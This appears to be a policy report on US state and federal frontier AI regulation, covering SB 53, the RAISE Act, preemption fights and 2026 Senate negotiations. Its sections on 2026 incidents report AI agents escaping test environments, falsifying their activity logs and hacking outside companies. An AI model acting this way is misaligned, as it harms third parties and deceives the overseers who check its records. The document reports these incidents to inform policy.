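The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute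 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries are confidential, but they matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling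 it.

Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework. Publishing the framework limits this somewhat, because journalists, investors and rivals can see when a company weakens its commitments.

| | California | New York |
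|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after confirming it or having reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
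| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both laws require smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents and publish basic information, but they set civil penalties only for large developers. Even for those developers, the penalties are modest. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

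New York's law is stronger than California's in that its new office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, without returning to the legislature. This power could matter more than the penalties. Large developers must also register with the office and pay for its work. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration, though the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Registration differs from a typical licence because the office does not judge whether a model is safe.

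### How the parties voted

SB 1047 passed the California Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024. Opposition had grown by late August, when the Assembly approved it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Democrats held 62 of the 80 Assembly seats, so at least 14 of them did not vote for it. Newsom vetoed the bill, and an override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

SB 53 first passed the Senate by 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it. But this was in May 2025, before Wiener added the duties on frontier developers. The Assembly passed the expanded bill by 59 to 7, and the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez among the supporters. The Senate then approved it by 29 to 8, close to a party-line split.

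New York's original RAISE Act had at least one Republican sponsor, Senator Tony Palumbo, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The Senate passed the amended version 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Democrats held at most 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted yes. The vote may not show strong bipartisan support for regulation, because Hochul had already signed the stricter original, which gave senators who wanted lighter rules good reason to vote for the amendment.

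### Why the governors resisted

Both governors accepted disclosure requirements but rejected rules that would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous for a company to have released. Newsom said SB 1047 covered the wrong models, while Hochul said the RAISE Act was too vague.

Hochul's complaint is partly fair, because there is no agreed test for when the risk from a frontier model becomes unreasonable, and a company facing a $30 million penalty would want one. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, and a flexible standard can adapt to a technology that would soon make a detailed rule obsolete. New York could also have kept the prohibition and told a regulator to define it more precisely.

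Economic interests probably mattered too. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state also relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom work in technology. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put California's position as a global centre of innovation at "tremendous risk". Prominent Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, which made it easier for Newsom to side with the industry.

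By the time Hochul decided, California had a law she could copy. Matching it spared companies a second set of definitions and undercut the complaint that states were creating a confusing patchwork. It also weakened New York's law by carrying over the concessions Wiener had made in Sacramento.

### The first serious test

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that summer "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Many people had expected a frontier safety law to cover this kind of event. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment, left messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported.

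Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that this exclusion covered the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording leaves some room for disagreement, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A reporting law is not much use if it is unclear whether hundreds of agents breaking into another company must be reported.

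Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The early RAISE draft had a similar definition. The final New York law uses California's narrower one, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply to a similar breach unless the new office adds a broader reporting rule.

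The missing audits also mattered. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach, but only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and let public bodies verify what companies say. But in this case the state depended on OpenAI to volunteer the evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

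Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the breach. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want a stronger SB 53. Newsom's November recommendations on independent oversight and shutdown powers resemble parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed. In early December legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, would decide whether to sign it.

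Any stronger law would also have to survive in court. Companies could argue that compulsory publication violates their freedom of speech, or that one state is regulating business conducted in another. New York's drafters anticipated the second argument by limiting the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Under both laws, if a judge strikes down one provision, the rest should stand. California's also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a challenger with a good preemption argument would not need to defeat the whole statute.

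### Republican-led states

Republican legislators have proposed frontier laws too. The Carnegie Endowment reported that in Michigan, where the parties share power, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act in 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups her bill with California's and New York's laws because they all centre on published safety frameworks. But the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 review of enacted frontier laws includes none from a Republican-led state.

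Utah came closer than most states to passing a frontier AI law. In 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill, which did not become law. Utah had already regulated mental health chatbots in 2025, with rules on disclosure and the sale of users' data. Utah Republicans were willing to regulate AI, but the frontier bill put them in conflict with a president of their own party.

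In Florida, Republicans disagreed with one another over AI regulation. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights", a broad package that included protections for children and consumers. Many lawmakers doubted that Florida should regulate so aggressively when the Trump administration wanted to accelerate AI, according to *AI Policy Contagion*, a critical survey of state proposals by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The state House did not pass the package in the 2026 regular session. In California and New York, by contrast, legislators wanted stricter rules than their governors did.

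Texas passed a general AI law, the Responsible AI Governance Act, which Built In lists with SB 53 among the most notable state laws. Its Republican author, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed wide duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, then dropped most of them after businesses objected. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct. The law is binding, but like the federal hacking statute it depends on intent, so it is poorly suited to accidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

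## Attempts to override state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill and then the annual defence bill. Both attempts failed, partly because other Republicans opposed them. Trump then issued an executive order that has put pressure on states, but no court has struck down a state AI law as a result.

### The ten-year moratorium

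The moratorium began as a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the centre of Trump's domestic agenda. With some exceptions, the House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decision systems, and it created no federal rules to replace them. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimated that it would have stopped more than 1,000 state bills, although most state AI bills never become law.

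The House passed the package 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. It contained hundreds of pages of tax and spending measures, so the result is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose opposition would have defeated the bill, said afterwards that she would have voted no had she known about the clause.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. An ordinary bill to block state AI laws would have needed 60 votes. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and it takes 60 votes to overcome a valid objection. A plain ban on state laws would probably violate the rule, but a new condition on federal spending might not.

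Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), his version created a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and restricted only states' access to that fund if they regulated AI. But Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the Commerce Department could cancel the $42.45 billion it had already committed to the states for broadband and reissue it with the moratorium attached. Cruz denied this. If Cantwell was right, the new fund, worth 1.2% of the broadband programme, would have let the department impose the moratorium on every state that wanted to keep its broadband grant.

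The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found another weakness in the text, which let private parties invoke the moratorium in court. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could count as a condition of a grant, but LawAI argued that lawsuits by people outside the grant agreement were not a condition on spending. The Senate removed the moratorium before it had to settle the question.

### Why some Republicans objected

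Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and artists. Her state, home to the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She argued that states should keep such laws until Congress passed its own protections, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies, saw the moratorium as a gift to them and said he would work with Democrats to remove it.

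Greene called the clause a violation of states' rights and said it was dangerous to restrict the states when nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her second objection was closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than most Republican objections were. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the provision because it would stop states from protecting their residents. Other Republicans objected because they valued AI laws their states had already passed or feared losing broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

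### The 99 to 1 vote

Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. However, a law would have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase against the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

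The compromise had momentum until Blackburn withdrew, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Trump signed the rest of the package on July 4.

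Fewer Republicans opposed the moratorium than the lopsided result suggests. Deleting it took a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans to join them. Once the compromise collapsed, supporters of the moratorium could expect to lose and had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure. They also wanted to pass the rest of the package, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for it with the AI provision included. The Senate passed the package 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it.

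The vote showed that a federal override with no federal protections behind it was politically weak, but not that 99 senators, or even 51, wanted binding federal rules. Senators could vote to delete the moratorium because they wanted strict limits on frontier developers, or because they wanted no federal AI law and preferred to leave the matter to the states. Even the amendment's sponsors emphasised different things. Markey promised to work on "responsible guardrails for AI", as quoted in Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. Cantwell wanted a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

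Catastrophic risk was also a minor issue in the debate. No state had a frontier safety law in force on July 1, 2025. The state laws that Cantwell defended after the vote dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A senator could care strongly about those issues and have no opinion on whether frontier developers should submit to outside audits.

### The defence bill

By November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, and Trump publicly backed the idea. Congress passes this defence bill every year, and few members want to vote against it because of a clause on AI. But the bill does not qualify for reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes in the Senate. Even if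 every Republican voted for it, seven Democrats would have had to accept preemption.

Several Republicans were also opposed. DeSantis said that stripping states of the power to regulate AI would be a subsidy for large technology companies. Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, citing risks to "the most vulnerable among us, our children". In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out. Neither chamber voted on the measure, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have supported it.

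The White House had already been preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order that leaked on November 19 proposed using broadband money to pressure the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Cruz had relied on the same programme.

### Trump's order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed the order three weeks later. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls on Congress to pass a national standard and tells federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws in the meantime. The Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force must argue that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department must publish a list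 of onerous laws, and states with laws on it lose access to some of their broadband money. Other agencies must consider giving grants only to states that promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal that Trump's advisers had to write for Congress. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on child safety laws, but the order does not bar the task force from challenging one in court or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous.

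Frontier safety laws have no exemption. The Commerce Department must list laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, and the California and New York laws consist mostly of disclosure requirements. The list is meant to help the task force choose which laws to challenge, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications networks, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI models.

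| Step in the order | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Justice Department set it up on January 9 |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11 | Not published by late April |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | About $20 billion still on hold at the end of June |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11 | Draft opened for comment on July 1 |
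| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not fall due until the list appeared |
| Proposal for legislation | None | White House framework published on March 20 |

### Pressure through broadband money

The funding threat concerns non-deployment funds, the part of a state's broadband allocation left over after it pays to build networks. States hoped to spend this money on uses such as training workers and connecting schools and libraries. The agency in charge told Congress in June that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, it began taking applications to use leftover money for locations that earlier rounds had missed, Roll Call reported in *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*. More guidance on the rest was not coming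 soon, according to Neenan.

The threat has had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported in April that Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million. Broadband officials in New Mexico, which was waiting for $293 million, were also watching the order, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. But withholding money from nearly every state is a clumsy way to influence particular ones, because until the Commerce Department named the onerous laws, a state could not tell whether dropping an AI bill would release its money.

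Democratic-led states seem to have been harder to deter. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Trump issued the order, and the Illinois legislature passed the country's first requirement for independent audits of frontier developers with bipartisan support, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). In Republican-led states, Missouri hesitated and Utah's frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it. These are only a few cases, and each state had its own politics, but they suggest that the president can discourage frontier regulation most easily where his own party governs.

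### The lawsuits

The administration's first court challenge to a state AI law was against a 2024 Colorado law. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, which can influence decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The government argued that the law was discriminatory because it pushed companies to adjust their systems according to race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said that states could not legally make AI companies put "woke DEI ideology" into their products, as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

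This argument would be difficult to use against a frontier safety law. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge let the government join under a civil rights statute that covers equal protection claims (claims that a state treats people unequally). A duty to publish a safety framework does not treat anyone differently by race or sex. The Justice Department would need other arguments against California or New York, such as the order's claims about free speech and interstate commerce.

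No judge has ruled on the merits in Colorado. The parties agreed that the state would not enforce the law until after a decision on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The pause also covers the replacement, and xAI does not have to request the injunction until the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

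The administration plausibly contributed to Colorado's retreat, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. Legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025. Faegre Drinker notes that the new text came from the state's AI working group, which proposed it in March, before xAI sued. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The other case is in Minnesota, where a law that took effect in August bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to block the law on free speech grounds. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department took no position on xAI's request for an injunction but argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. Criticising this law was awkward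 because many Republicans had opposed the moratorium in order to protect children online.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. He also found no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He wrote "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, so the ruling gives other states little guidance on whether their own AI laws are constitutional. xAI has appealed.

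The Federal Trade Commission has tried a different argument in a draft policy statement of July 1, which suggests that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The theory is that a state cannot require a model to alter truthful answers if federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Colorado had already repealed the law that the draft used as its example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The privacy group EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute but does not bind judges.

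### One national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules make compliance expensive, particularly for start-ups that cannot hire lawyers in every state. In his order, Trump also argues that American companies need to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with foreign adversaries, and that some states are in effect regulating business outside their borders. Insurance Journal reported that Google and OpenAI have both supported taking AI regulation away from the states.

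The cost argument is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because their strictest duties apply to a few large companies and the California and New York definitions largely match. A better argument for national frontier rules is that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and federal agencies have classified intelligence and technical staff that states lack. That argument supports regulation of frontier developers by Congress, but the moratorium would have left them with no federal duties. The Center for American Progress quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoting the moratorium as "a single national standard for AI", though it contained no standard for companies to meet.

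A 2023 Supreme Court ruling also makes the claim about state borders harder to defend. The Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. Companies could still argue that a particular AI law burdens national trade far more than it benefits the state, but they would need evidence of that burden.

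State officials reply that they are dealing with harms that Congress has not addressed. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. State attorneys general also have an interest in the outcome, since preemption would take cases away from their offices. Yet many of them also want federal regulation, and in September 2026 a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

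## The 2026 Senate talks on catastrophic risk

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the federal government stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Two were Republicans with the power to advance the bill: John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had tried to block state AI laws a year earlier. The third was Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and in early December Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models.

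### The warnings of summer and September

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. A Meta model also hacked a company during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

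Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that several other current and former employees of the two companies had publicly voiced similar fears. Anthropic's chief executive then called for the industry to slow down, and parts of the industry were asking the government to act, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026).

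These events drew attention to the Senate talks, but the work had begun earlier. Thune and Klobuchar had already gotten a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, and their new bill built on it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### What the draft would have done

Cruz's position had changed considerably by the time of these talks. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes the "light-touch" plan he published in September 2025. The plan included a regulatory "sandbox" meant to encourage innovation, and it could have preempted state rules. A year later he was discussing a duty of care for frontier developers.

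The negotiators did not publish a text, so public knowledge of the bill comes mainly from Reuters, which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises that reporting. The bill would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

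The senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. That would have made the duty of care much more useful, because an official who can demand evidence before release may find a problem in time to use the blocking power.

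On paper, this was stronger than anything California or New York had enacted. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty of care, and the final state laws let companies write their own safety frameworks. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the details could make a power to block releases strong or nearly useless. If a block stayed in place during a lawsuit, a company could lose months of sales even if it won. If a judge could suspend the block while the case continued, the company might release the model before anyone had decided whether it was safe. A later ruling would do little good if the company had published the model's weights, because people would already have copies.

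The bill's scope was also uncertain. It would have applied to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not have covered AI agents breaking out of tests and into other companies' computers, which had alarmed people over the summer.

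### Who would run the tests

Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test the models. Republicans emphasised that industry had to be involved in any federal standard. Roll Call reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who was about to retire, wanted companies to work out their own rules first, after which Congress could "codify some of them".

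The dispute mattered because officials would rely on the tester's evidence to block a model. If a company chose and paid its tester, officials might have little independent reason to overrule a favourable result. Government testers would be more independent, but they would need computing power, security clearances and staff who could earn far more at the companies they were testing. They would also need enough time with each model, an issue the companies had already fought over when Trump was drafting his voluntary framework.

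Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said at a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks that federal experts, including those at the National Laboratories, had to lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The laboratories already employ nuclear weapons scientists with access to classified information, which a private auditor would struggle to match. Cantwell did not take part in the September negotiations, although she had given the negotiators feedback earlier.

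### From momentum to standstill

Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess, then cancelled it to focus on child safety legislation. The talks picked up again in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

The optimism lasted about a day. Cantwell posted her concerns on X on September 9, and on September 11 *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the legislation should go. Gold still considered it the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year.

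By September 15, Thune was calling the bill the "right approach" but saying he would have to see "if it gets any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote because there was little time left and the party had other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Congress was about to leave for the election campaign, and the House would be away for six weeks.

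Individual senators offered narrower or more drastic bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control, while Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of these bills to move. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill because he thought a larger one would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session too.

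On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, as quoted in Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### Warner's bill

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have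 had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The 45-day period would have been mandatory, and it was 15 days longer than the maximum in Trump's voluntary framework. But the ordinary reporting deadline was 30 days, twice as long as California's. Warner said the bill was as "pared down as possible", and he had left workforce and liability questions for later.

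An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would have required companies to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would have paid at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. After ten days, the minimum total would equal California's maximum penalty for a violation. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so. Covering modifiable models matters when weights are public, because users can retrain those models after release.

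Cruz's objection was enough to stop the September bill. He said it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", warned about competition with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped the markup. But the public had not seen the text of his own bill either. His complaint about federal authority is harder to assess, because he was negotiating a bill that would reportedly have let the government block models. If by "independent judges" he meant that a court should approve a block in advance, the government would have to prove its case before stopping a release. Under the draft as Reuters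 described it, a company would have to go to court to get a block lifted. This difference could determine the outcome when the evidence about a new model is unclear.

Warner probably did not expect to win. Senators often request unanimous consent for a contested bill to make an opponent object in public, and Warner got Cruz to explain his objections on the record. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. Belmore (2026) reported on October 1, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate.

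### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Republican senator Josh Hawley, who had fought the moratorium in 2025, supported compulsory testing. His bill with Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI systems and assess risks including loss of human control. As introduced in September 2025, the bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. It would not set a safety standard that systems had to meet.

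The Energy Department is a sensible place for this work because it runs the National Laboratories. The bill would give the department evidence about dangerous models, but Congress would have to pass another law to let it block a model that took part in the programme and performed badly. Roll Call reported that Hawley was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

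In September he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that the summer's break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Hawley made a national security case in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment. He was also planning a separate bill on AI companies' legal liability.

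### Cantwell's October framework

Cantwell published her own plan on October 7, which called for enforceable AI testing standards. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill by Indiana Republican Todd Young to put the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law and have it develop voluntary standards.

Under the framework, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and agents escaping from test environments. Companies could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and independent experts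 would test models continuously.

This is close to a licensing system, with auditors deciding whether a company may release its model. Cantwell proposed dividing the testing by expertise. An aide to her committee told Roll Call, in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), that weapons risks might need national security specialists, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether agents deceive their operators. Her proposal is a practical answer to the question that had divided the negotiators, but it leaves open who would choose and pay the outside testers.

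The framework was a list of principles without legislative text. The aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal but that senators would have to work them out while drafting. Until they did, nobody could tell how severe the penalty would be for a company that ignored an audit.

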